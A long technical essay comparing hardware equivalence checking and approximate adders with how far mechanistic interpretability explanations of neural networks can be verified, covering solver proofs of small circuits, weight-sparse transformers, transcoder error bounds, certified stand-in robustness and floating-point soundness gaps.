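Without a final normalization step, each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual vector r, plus a constant. Let u be the list of weights for the right token and v the list for the wrong one. The right token's lead, or margin, is

m = (u − v) · r + constant

If each number in r changes by at most ε, the worst case is that every change works against the right token. The change to the i-th number then costs ε|uᵢ − vᵢ|, and the total cost is ε times the sum of these absolute differences. The right token stays ahead as long as the cost is smaller than m, so the largest safe change, called the radius, is

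ρ = m / Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|

Take a vector with three numbers, r = (0.4, 0.1, 0.7), and no constants. The weights are (2, −1, 0.5) for the double mark and (−1, 1, 0.5) for the single mark. The logits are then 1.05 and 0.05, so the double mark leads by 1. The weights differ by 3, −2 and 0, and the absolute values add up to 5. The radius is

1 / 5 = 0.2

As a check, lowering the first number by 0.2, from 0.4 to 0.2, and raising the second by 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3, reduces the lead to 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.3 = 0, a tie. Any smaller change leaves the double mark ahead. The third number has no effect because it has the same weight for both tokens.

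This formula is exact, unlike the bounds for image networks, because only one linear step lies between the changed vector and the answer. In the real circuit, where the vector has 768 numbers, the smallest radius across the prompts was 0.01515 and the median was 0.0226. Somani had set ε at 0.01, so every prompt passed.

It is hard to say how much protection this offers. Near the output of the full model, the numbers in a vector typically have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a change of 0.01 is small. Such a change also doesn't obviously correspond to anything a user might type, and changing a word in the prompt could move the vector much further.

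### What the solver adds to enumeration

Somani acknowledges that anyone can run 1,280 prompts and compare the answers. He argues that verification adds exact invariance, robustness to a continuous range of changes, explicit counterexamples, inputs that show why each edge is needed, and a traceable path from the model's weights to exact arithmetic.

Some of these results are redundant, or nearly so. If the circuit agrees with the program on every prompt, and the program ignores the words inside the quotation, then the circuit's choice can't depend on those words either, so invariance follows. Edge necessity nearly follows too, because the circuit is a single chain. Cutting it anywhere stops information about the opening mark from reaching the output, so the circuit should give the same answer every time and be wrong on half the prompts. Somani found that removing any of the three edges did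 break half of them, or 640 prompts.

Robustness is the exception because it covers infinitely many vectors for each prompt, so testing could not establish it. Here, a short formula is enough to determine whether it holds. The solver's search took no measurable time in the final verification because nothing was left to search for. Exact fractions remove doubt about rounding in the proof, but not in the model as a computer normally runs it.

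A hardware solver is valuable because it can cover 2¹²⁸ inputs, which nobody could list. Somani's final check covers only the prompts on its list. A new list would need new calculations, and the circuit can fail on inputs outside the current one. He has kept one counterexample, an artificial input of at most three tokens, to show this limit.

He has published the code and the records for each prompt, so others could repeat the verification. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a critique yet.

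### Weight-sparse transformers

Somani's circuit has the same rough outline as one that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found in a model designed to be understandable from the start. Nearly all the weights in their weight-sparse transformers are zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer entries until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron has few enough connections for someone to trace.

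To find the circuit for a task, the researchers trained a mask that selects which components to keep, and replaced the rest with their average activations. The training rewarded both good performance and small circuits. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss.

Their circuit for closing quotation marks in Python code has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single weight. An early MLP layer produces two signals. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. This explanation is far more detailed than "MLP layer 0" in Somani's circuit, but it is supported by ablation and patching, not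 proof.

Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose a single mark. *Sparse Transformer* limits activity instead of weights, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether even single weights have a recognizable meaning.

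The main criticism concerns how researchers extract the circuits. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than ordinary models. But the same pruning method found a circuit for a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for a sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he".

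In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Every prompt used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person. Many of the pruned circuits did this, and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those prompts right, so it must have been using some other method. Drori also found nodes that responded to different things in the full model and the pruned circuit.

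Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself. A commenter on the post suggested that the problem arises because a method that can delete any combination of nodes can pick deletions whose effects cancel out. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to delete. Drori set the deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages but may have made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues had already written that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

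Layer normalization made the problem worse, because it scales a pruned circuit's weaker signal back up, so the circuit can appear to need fewer nodes than it does. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, the circuits needed far more nodes to perform equally well. Somani's model doesn't have this problem. But he also sets everything outside the circuit to zero, so his proof doesn't show that the circuit's parts behave the same way when the rest of the model is running.

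### Perfect scores that a solver refuted

In a separate test, Somani also used the sparse circuits from Gao and colleagues, but left them unchanged. The method, which he had described in January in *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), starts by training a small ReLU network to match the circuit's answers on every short sequence from a small set of tokens. The next step is to search for a program, built from simple parts such as counters and switches, that fits the examples. Finally, a solver looks for a sequence on which the program and the small network disagree.

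For brackets, the solver proved that no such sequence exists. For quotation marks, the program had matched 100% of the examples used to find it, but the solver returned a three-token counterexample: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program output a double mark to close the quotation, which looks right, but it misdescribes the circuit because the circuit and the small network both output a single mark.

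The proof for brackets is about the small network, so it applies to the circuit only because the two were compared on every sequence in the domain. The counterexample doesn't depend on that comparison, since anyone can run the circuit on those three tokens.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) reports a similar result for transformers that are restricted during training so that software can convert them into Python code. One of these had to replace each number in a list with the number of times it appears. It scored 100% on its test set, but a solver found that it failed on a list of seven 4s, answering six instead of seven.

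Because the program was readable, Lee and colleagues could see why. It counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because seven was never an answer in the training examples. They then ran a second model of the same design on all 335,922 lists of up to seven numbers drawn from six symbols, and it failed on 42, or about one in 8,000. A random sample of 1,000 of these lists would have an 88% chance of missing every failure.

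Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, and each was correct on all 335,922 lists. Here the task was defined before the network existed, so when the network didn't match the definition, the researchers could fix the network, as a chip designer would fix a chip.

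## Approximate adders and approximate explanations: what a tolerance changes

Some chips don't have to give exact answers. Viewers won't notice a pixel that is very slightly too dark, so the designer of an image-processing chip may accept small errors to get a smaller circuit that uses less power. Engineers call this approximate computing. As interpretability researchers usually do, they know from the start that the implementation will disagree with its specification, and they have to decide how much disagreement to accept.

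### An adder that drops its carries

One common approximate adder adds the upper bits exactly but replaces the full adder for each of the lowest bits with an OR gate, and passes no carry from the lower bits to the upper ones. In a 4-bit version with two approximate bits, 6 + 5 (0110 + 0101) gives 10 in the upper bits and 11 in the lower bits, so the result is 1011, which is 11 in decimal and correct. For 7 + 3 (0111 + 0011), the upper bits are 01 and the lower bits are 11, so the result is 0111, which is 7 in decimal instead of 10.

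An OR gate goes wrong here only when both its inputs are 1. It then outputs 1, when it should output 0 and send a carry. For any two binary numbers x and y,

x + y = (x OR y) + (x AND y)

where OR and AND work bit by bit. The adder leaves out the last term, so its error is exactly the AND of the two pairs of low bits. Each bit of that AND is 1 for a quarter of all inputs, which gives these errors:

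| Error | Share of inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9/16 |
| 1 | 3/16 |
| 2 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 1/16 |

Ziad and Sakib (2025), in *HALOC-AxA*, simulated a 32-bit adder of this kind with ten approximate bits. It needed 1,542 transistors, while an exact adder needed 2,208, and it used 19% less energy per addition. Across 10 million random inputs, its average error was 255.7, close to the formula's prediction of (2¹⁰ − 1)/4, or 255.75.

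### Measures of error

Let f be the exact circuit, f′ the approximate one and p(x) the probability of input x. Engineers mostly use three measures:

| Measure | Definition | OR adder | Adder that is exact except that 15 + 15 gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Total p(x) of inputs where f′(x) ≠ f(x) | 7/16 | 1/256 |
| Mean error | Sum of p(x) · \|f(x) − f′(x)\| | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Worst-case error | Largest \|f(x) − f′(x)\| | 3 | 30 |

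The second adder looks far better on the first two measures and far worse on the third. Meng, Qian and De Micheli (2025) point out in *Simulation-Guided Approximate Logic Synthesis Under the Maximum Error Constraint* that occasional large errors can leave visible marks in an image even if the average error is low.

The first two measures also depend on how often each input occurs. For example, if one of the two numbers is always a multiple of 4, the OR adder is never wrong. The worst case depends only on which inputs are possible.

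All of this assumes that the output is a number. The OR adder computes 7 + 1 as 7, which is off by only 1, but its output, 0111, differs from the correct answer, 1000, in all four bits. For circuits used in communication, Meng and colleagues consider the number of wrong bits a more suitable measure.

Engineers typically estimate the average error by random sampling, according to *Integrating Approximate Logic Synthesis into Approximate High-Level Synthesis* (2026). Sampling can estimate an average well but miss the worst case, just as random tests would probably have missed the Pentium's division fault.

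### A miter with a threshold

To check the worst-case error, engineers replace the miter's bit-by-bit comparison with a subtraction. The combined circuit computes the absolute difference between the two outputs and outputs 1 if it is greater than a threshold B. Any input that makes the circuit output 1 is a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, the worst-case error is at most B. For the OR adder, the solver finds a counterexample such as 3 + 3 when B is 2 and proves that there is none when B is 3, so the worst-case error is exactly 3. When B is 0, this is an ordinary equivalence check.

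A SAT solver can't calculate the mean error this way, because it only determines whether a bad input exists and doesn't count how many there are. Binary decision diagrams can count. Mrazek (2022), in *Optimization of BDD-based Approximation Error Metrics Calculations*, describes how to build a diagram for each bit of the error, read off the probability that the bit is 1, and add up the probabilities weighted by the value of each bit. For the OR adder that is

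1 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 0.75

The same diagrams also give the worst-case error. The software checks whether the highest bit of the error can ever be 1. If it can, the software keeps only the inputs that make it 1. Either way, it then moves on to the next bit. Mrazek's improved version takes a few seconds for a 32-bit adder. The diagrams grow exponentially for multipliers, but SAT solvers can determine the worst-case error of multipliers of up to 32 bits. So an engineer may be able to prove the worst-case error of a large multiplier but only estimate its average error.

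Meng and colleagues use the threshold miter to design circuits as well as check them. Their tool starts with an exact circuit and tries thousands of small simplifications, such as replacing one wire with another or with a constant 0. It first simulates each change on up to 8,192 inputs and rejects it if any error exceeds the threshold. It accepts a remaining change only if the solver proves that the error stays within the threshold on every input. If the solver runs out of time, the tool rejects the change. Allowing an error of 1 reduced the area of an 8-bit adder by 24%. A 16-bit multiplier shrank by only 6%, even with errors of up to 84 allowed.

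### Errors in combination

An exact checker can merge two wires once it has proved them equal. A checker that allows a tolerance can't do this, because agreement within a tolerance isn't transitive. If each version of a design is within 1 of the one before, the design could differ from the original by 10 after ten changes. An engineer who replaces one part at a time and compares each version only with the one before could end up with a circuit far outside the tolerance, even though every check passed. Meng and colleagues avoid this by comparing the whole circuit with the exact original after every change.

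Using the same part repeatedly can be just as bad. Suppose a wider version of the OR adder keeps a running total. If the total is 3, adding 1 gives 3. After a thousand additions of 1, the total is still 3 instead of 1,003, although no addition was off by more than 1.

The mean error was calculated for random inputs, so it doesn't apply to a running total, which isn't random. Once the total's two lowest bits are both 1, the OR gates keep them at 1. Every later addition then loses the value of the new number's two lowest bits, which averages 1.5 for random numbers, twice the mean error in the table. The worst-case error still limits the total loss. Each addition loses at most 3, so a thousand additions lose at most 3,000, and adding 3 a thousand times to a total of 3 loses exactly that much.

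Some measures of disagreement, including the KL divergence that interpretability researchers often use, don't add up in this way. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 50%, a simplified version gives it 10%, and a further simplification gives it 0.1%, with all the remaining probability on one other word. The divergence is 0.51 for the first step and 0.37 for the second, but 2.76 from the original to the final version, about three times the sum. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) shows that there is no limit to how much worse the combined divergence can be, and calls this a severe obstacle to building models in stages.

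Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, doesn't have this problem. In the same example, the steps are 0.4 and 0.099, and the total is 0.499. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves that, for an error measure based on this distance, the total error along a chain of simplified causal models is at most the sum of the errors at each step, if the interventions at each level correspond to those at the next.

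### Twelve layers

In a neural network, each layer can also magnify the errors it receives. This matters because much interpretability research now studies a stand-in for the model. For example, a transcoder is a wide network trained to imitate one MLP layer. It uses only a few of its features on any input, and researchers find these easier to label than the original neurons. They may replace every MLP layer in a model with a transcoder.

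Suppose each replacement adds an error of at most 0.01, and each layer at most doubles any difference in its input. The error is then at most 0.01 after one layer, 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 after two and 0.07 after three. After 12 layers, the number in GPT-2 small, the bound is

0.01 × (2¹² − 1) = 40.95

To keep the final bound below 1, each replacement would have to be accurate to about 0.00024. The bound depends heavily on how much each layer magnifies differences. If each layer can increase them by at most 10%, the bound after 12 layers is 0.21, and if no layer can increase them, it is 0.12.

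Such bounds are too pessimistic when the worst cases can't all happen together. A layer may double a difference in one direction and shrink it in most others, and there may be no input for which every error points in the direction that the next layer magnifies most. Errors may also cancel. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) replaced layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter model with transcoders, and the resulting model agreed with the original about the most likely next token 98.7% of the time, which a doubling bound would hardly have predicted. But this figure is an average over a limited set of prompts and covers only the top token, so it doesn't rule out prompts on which the errors accumulate. In the running total, the errors always have the same sign, so the pessimistic bound is exactly right.

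*DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in an image generator with transcoders and compares the finished images for 512 prompts, because small errors in each block could add up to a substantial change in the image.

Testing the full replacement still requires choosing what input each stand-in receives. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* distinguishes between giving each stand-in the signal from the original model and giving it the signal from the earlier stand-ins, including their errors. A third test replaces only one layer at a time. A stand-in that did the same computation as the original would score about the same on all three tests, so a large gap suggests that errors are building up between layers.

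### Choosing a tolerance

Hardware designers base their error tolerance on what the product needs. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Gate-Level Static Approximate Adders*, processed photographs with 32-bit adders and settled on ten approximate bits by trial and error. Ziad and Sakib used a score for structural similarity between images, where above 0.90 counts as high quality and above 0.70 as acceptable. The OR adder scored 0.75, while their own design, with about half the OR adder's mean error, scored 0.92.

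This still requires judgment, because the measures can disagree. In Balasubramanian's tests, the adder with the best signal-to-noise ratio did not have the best structural similarity. That adder made both positive and negative errors, which nearly canceled on average. The OR adder's errors always make the sum too small, which helps explain why its signal-to-noise ratio was among the worst. Its mean error ignores the sign, so it doesn't show this bias.

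A trained network has no data sheet listing the permitted error of each layer, and an explanation often has no particular use that would determine how accurate it must be. The researcher therefore has to choose a tolerance, and a looser one lets more explanations pass. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a neural circuit ε-faithful if it preserves the model's performance on a task to within ε, and considers cases where two circuits with little overlap are both ε-faithful.

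That paper also states that a circuit faithful on a task is faithful on any single prompt from it, up to the same tolerance. This would hold for a worst-case tolerance, but the paper measures accuracy averaged over a set of prompts, which doesn't guarantee faithfulness on each one. The adder with a mean error of 0.12, for example, has a worst-case error of 30.

It also isn't obvious whether the tolerance should apply to activations or to the model's final predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested a simpler replacement, which keeps only a few of the original neurons in each layer and adjusts their combined output with a trained linear map. In the language model Gemma 3 4B, this replacement preserved the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the layers' outputs much less accurately. Adding terms to the reconstruction improved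 the match with the layers' outputs but not the predictions. Part of what a transcoder captures therefore seems not to affect the model's behavior, at least on the text tested. A strict tolerance on activations could reject this replacement for errors that don't affect the predictions, while a tolerance on predictions could accept a replacement that computes them differently from the original model.

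### What the leftover error contains

Suppose a network learned to compute exactly what the OR adder computes, and a researcher explained it as "this network adds". With a tolerance of 3, the explanation would pass on every possible input. Four of the input bits completely determine the remaining error, although it might look like noise. The error shows that the network doesn't carry, and the tolerance would hide this, the most interesting fact about how the network works.

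Real leftovers seem to combine systematic omissions with what may be structureless noise of the kind that weakened the compact proofs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, concludes that the errors of sparse stand-ins include systematic omissions, because parts of the error are predictable and stand-ins of different sizes fail in the same contexts. The model also depends on what the stand-ins omit. Researchers often keep the leftover as an "error node" so that they can remove it and see how the model changes. The survey cites an experiment in which removing these nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and MLP layers did less damage.

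Error nodes can also make agreement meaningless. A common method adds them to a replacement model so that it matches the original exactly on a chosen prompt. They guarantee this match however little the labeled features contribute, much as a contradictory constraint guarantees that a hardware check will pass. The replacement model can still be a useful starting point for studying the features, but the exact match isn't evidence that they explain the answer.

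One way to tell noise from mechanism is to test whether the error can be predicted on new inputs. For the OR adder, plotting the errors against the low bits would show the pattern immediately. Failing to find a pattern is weaker evidence, since the researcher may not have looked at the right variables.

### The model's own mistakes

The exact circuit used as the reference for an approximate adder gives the correct sum. A neural network's output can be wrong, and researchers disagree about whether an explanation should match that output or the correct answer.

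*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) takes the strict view that an ideal circuit replicates the full model's behavior rather than simply doing best at the task. Mueller and colleagues regard both closeness to the model and performance on the task as valid goals, and their benchmark scores the two separately.

Someone who wants to locate the useful parts of a model can reasonably ignore its mistakes. Ignoring them is harder to justify in a claim about how the model works, because a wrong answer is often the best evidence of which method produced it. The OR adder's answer of 7 for 7 + 3 is better evidence of its design than any sum it gets right. In GPT-2's name task, researchers traced many of the mistakes to heads that the published circuit had left out, although rare mistakes may sometimes be accidents that no algorithm explains.

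A single tolerance can't settle this, because GPT-2's mistakes on the name task are too rare to affect an average much. A researcher could instead set separate tolerances for the prompts the model gets right and the prompts it gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues already score these two groups separately.

### Certified bounds for stand-ins

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied worst-case checking to transcoders and sparse autoencoders, which researchers use as stand-ins for language models. Both reconstruct the residual stream from a small number of active features. Researchers usually report their average reconstruction error on ordinary text, but Ladner and Althoff wanted to know what happens when someone rewords a sentence.

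They collected sentences from Wikipedia and reworded them at three levels. The mildest replaces one word with a synonym, the next replaces all the content words before a target word, and the last has a language model rewrite the sentence. The activations from these versions define a box, which spans the lowest to the highest value of each number in the vector. An automated search then looks inside the box for the point that changes the 20 strongest features the most. The table gives the overlap, meaning the number of features in both top-20 lists divided by the number in either, for the worst layer of each model:

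| Model and stand-in | One synonym | All content words | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that the lists share 8 or 9 of their 20 features, and 0.05 means that they share about 2.

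In one example, the word "culture" in a sentence about growing a laboratory sample activated features labeled with topics such as mold growth and cell biology. The permitted changes include replacing "someone" with "somebody" earlier in the sentence, and the search found a point in the resulting box where all four biological features dropped out of the top eight. A safety system that relied on those labels could miss what the sentence was about.

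These results probably overstate the effect of real paraphrases. The box allows every number in the vector to vary independently, so it contains many combinations that no sentence would produce. A change in the features may also be correct. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the mildest paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in for an unstable model should be unstable too. A stand-in that always showed the same features would have perfect overlap but be useless.

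Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured how closely each stand-in matches the layer it replaces. They call a transcoder δ-equivalent to an MLP layer if

|MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ

for every number in the output and every point h in the box, where TC is the transcoder. For an autoencoder, the comparison is between its output and its input. As in a miter, a verifier examines the difference between the two networks and tries to prove that it never exceeds δ. It repeats this with different values to find the smallest δ it can prove, while a search for bad points shows how large δ must be at least. For the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B's autoencoder, the typical bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 for single synonyms, and 0.19 and 1.9 for full rewrites. The gaps were larger in later layers, and since the search found larger differences there too, loose proofs can't be the only cause.

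Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a method that penalizes larger ranges of possible errors, which reduced the certified bound by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell, from 74 to 14, which should make the results easier to read.

The new bound is still weak. Its median was about 50, while the box of paraphrases around a typical sentence had a radius of only 0.69. The proof therefore doesn't rule out autoencoder errors far larger than the changes the paraphrases made to the original signal. The effect of retraining also depends on the size of the box. Retraining reduced the median bound from 320 to 95 at a fixed radius of 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 at a radius of 0.01. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to a familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness, in which the retrained autoencoder is steadier across a wide range but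 less accurate close to the original sentence.

The features did not become much more stable either. The verifier can guarantee that a feature stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could outrank it anywhere in the box. Only 2 or 3 of the original 20 passed this test. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the fragility of GPT-2, which is plausible given its changing predictions. But the independent variation allowed by the box must also make the guarantee harder to obtain.

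Each proof covers one layer, with a box built from activations observed at that layer. The verifier's ranges become too wide to be useful when it carries a set of inputs through several layers, as in the 12-layer calculation. Ladner and Althoff propose proving instead that every output a layer can produce from inputs in its box lies inside the next layer's box. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small. Larger boxes would make the bounds looser, so they suggest developers might retrain parts of the language model to make it more stable. The proof would then be about a modified model, as with Somani's quotation circuit.

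## The cases compared: what a verification-grade explanation would have to provide

A hardware equivalence check compares only outputs. It passes both a ripple-carry adder and a carry-lookahead adder, because the chip only has to produce correct sums. An explanation of a neural network also makes a claim about how the network produces its output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this into their definition of the field, which requires explanations to be causal, mechanistic and falsifiable.

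The difference shows up even in XOR, which a designer can build in at least two ways:

(a OR b) AND (a NAND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

NAND is AND with its output inverted. Both formulas have the same truth table, so an equivalence check would accept either as an implementation of the other, but their internal signals differ. Suppose we run the first circuit on a = 0, b = 0, but replace the output of its OR gate with the value it has when both inputs are 1. The final AND gate now receives two 1s, and the answer changes from 0 to 1. In the second circuit, both inner signals are 0 whether the inputs are both 0 or both 1, so replacing them in the same way changes nothing. Because this intervention distinguishes circuits that no choice of a and b can, an explanation that names one formula is false if the network uses the other.

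Matched internal points matter for different reasons in the two fields. In SAT sweeping, matching the carries of two adders makes the proof shorter. If the adders had no matching wires, the check would take longer, but a pass would still show that they are equivalent. In interpretability, the match between a step of the algorithm and some activation in the network is part of the researcher's claim.

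### Eight requirements

An explanation that deserved as much trust as a passed equivalence check would need the following.

1. An executable specification. The explanation has to be a program that takes an input and returns an answer, along with the intermediate values it predicts. Otherwise its content may never enter the test, just as the faithfulness score of GPT-2's name circuit ignores the roles of its heads.
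2. A declared domain. This stops a result about a few hundred prompts from turning into a claim about the model in general. Whoever declares the domain also has to justify what it leaves out, since a wrong exclusion can hide a real failure.
3. A tolerance fixed in advance. A researcher who picks the tolerance after seeing the errors can always pass. It also needs a reason behind it, or it may be loose enough to hide the mechanism, as with the adder that never carries.
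4. A proof or a counterexample covering the whole domain. Averages hide individual failures, and samples miss rare ones. "Unknown" is an acceptable result too, provided that nobody counts it as a pass.
5. Internal correspondence, tested by intervention. This rules out an explanation that gets the right answers by a method the network doesn't use. Observing that an activation tracks some variable isn't enough, because the network may compute a value and never use it.
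6. An account of everything outside the circuit. Without one, the circuit may be able to do the task while the network does it some other way, like the bypass in Somani's rebuilt model.
7. An explanation simpler than the network. A copy of the network would meet every requirement above. It runs, it agrees with the original on every input, all its activations match, and nothing lies outside it. But it explains nothing.
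8. A trustworthy chain from the proof to the running model. A proof about idealized arithmetic can fail for the program that a computer actually runs.

Chip designers already have the specification, the domain, the tolerance (usually zero) and the proof. They don't need a test of mechanism or a measure of simplicity because any netlist that matches the specification is acceptable.

Simplicity is probably the hardest to define. Researchers have measured it by number of components, length of proof and bits of surprise, and these measures can disagree. Somani's circuit is very small if only its three edges are counted, but not if its unexplained MLP layer counts in full.

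### From the proof to the running model

Proofs about neural networks usually treat weights and activations as real numbers. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so a result can depend on the order of the operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in double precision, a format that keeps 53 binary digits:

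2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

In the first line, the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³, losing the 1. A layer of a network adds up many terms, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. The same weights therefore define many slightly different functions, and a proof over the real numbers may not describe any of them exactly. Szász and colleagues tested several leading verifiers, including one from the family that Hadad and colleagues used for image circuits. They used networks designed to expose the gap and showed that none of these verifiers reliably covers how a deployed network behaves.

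Jia and Rinard (2020) already described this problem in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They found images that a verifier had declared safe, even though the network, when run, classified an almost identical image differently.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much this matters in practice. He examined a certifier that ought to be about as trustworthy as such a tool can be, since its developers had formally verified it and it calculates with exact fractions. It approves an image if

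lead > L × ε

where the lead is how far the chosen class is ahead of a rival, ε is the largest permitted change to the image, and L limits how much the lead can change per unit of change in the image. The certifier overestimates L to be safe, so one might hope that the extra margin would absorb any rounding errors.

In three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for image changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far smaller than the 0.141 to 0.3 allowed in the standard tests on these networks. At the standard sizes, he searched around every certified test image and found no failures. He then altered the weights of the digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted change that altered the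 running network's answer. There may be more, because his search wasn't exhaustive.

Rounding therefore looks like a serious worry mainly when a network comes from someone with a reason to deceive. Murray separately calculates how far rounding can move the outputs for any permitted image, and requires a lead large enough to cover that as well. He checked the theory with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier he ran is a separate, unverified Python program, so the proof does not rule out errors in it.

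Hardware has similar gaps, but different people are responsible for closing them. A netlist consists of small standard cells from a library, and the equivalence checker relies on a description of what each cell does. Abraham explains that the library's developers certify that the transistors inside match the description, while custom cells must be verified separately. He also recommends using independent tools for synthesis and checking, with ordinary simulation as an extra check.

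Interpretability has no custom of independent checking. The team that proposes a circuit usually also writes the code that scores it, often with the same ablation method it used to find the circuit. A second team could repeat the interventions with its own code, which would take fairly little work.

### Several explanations for one network

Tests of mechanism don't necessarily single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

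They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label every neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent sets of labels in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with the two XOR formulas above and looking for groups of neurons that could represent the formulas' internal signals. They tested each candidate with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

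These totals make the disagreement look larger than it is, since many of the 85 circuits presumably differ by only one or two connections. The result for the two formulas is harder to dismiss, because they describe different computations and both passed a test meant to detect such differences.

The problem got worse with size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decline leveled off after four gates. A network that computes more functions may have fewer spare neurons to support alternative explanations. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These networks are all much smaller than a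 language model, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

Accounting for everything outside the circuit would remove some of the ambiguity. If a network contains two circuits that can each do the job alone, a full account has to include both, so the researcher can't choose between them. A preference for simplicity helps less. Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node. They also consider the more relaxed position of accepting several explanations, as long as each one helps people predict or control the network.

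Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They avoid the choice by asking whether two models share an interpretation, without requiring anyone to write it down. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. This could establish that two networks work alike, but it would not explain how either one works.

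### Axioms for an interpretation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, come closest to writing a standard down. They borrow from program analysis, where engineers often study a complicated program through a simplified version of it. They divide the network into a chain of parts and require the explanation to be a program with the same number of steps. Two translations connect them: α turns activations into the program's symbols, and γ turns symbols back into activations. There are four main axioms:

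| Question | Run the program from the start | Test one step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Do the program's values match the translated activations? | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence |
| Does the network's answer survive if the program's values replace its activations? | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |

Let xᵢ be the activations after part i of the network and hᵢ be step i of the program. Component equivalence then requires

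Pr[αᵢ(xᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁))] ≥ 1 − ε

for inputs from a stated distribution. Testing each step separately isn't enough, because errors can accumulate along the chain. If each of 20 steps were wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the program as a whole could be wrong on all of them.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. Each problem lists ten conditions, such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", and the model has to determine whether any choice of true and false values satisfies them all. A problem has at most five variables, so there are at most 32 choices. The model was right on 99.76% of test problems.

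According to the explanation, the model's first block sorts the text into conditions, and the second block tries the possible choices using 34 neurons, each of which responds to problems that particular choices satisfy. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the model answers "satisfiable".

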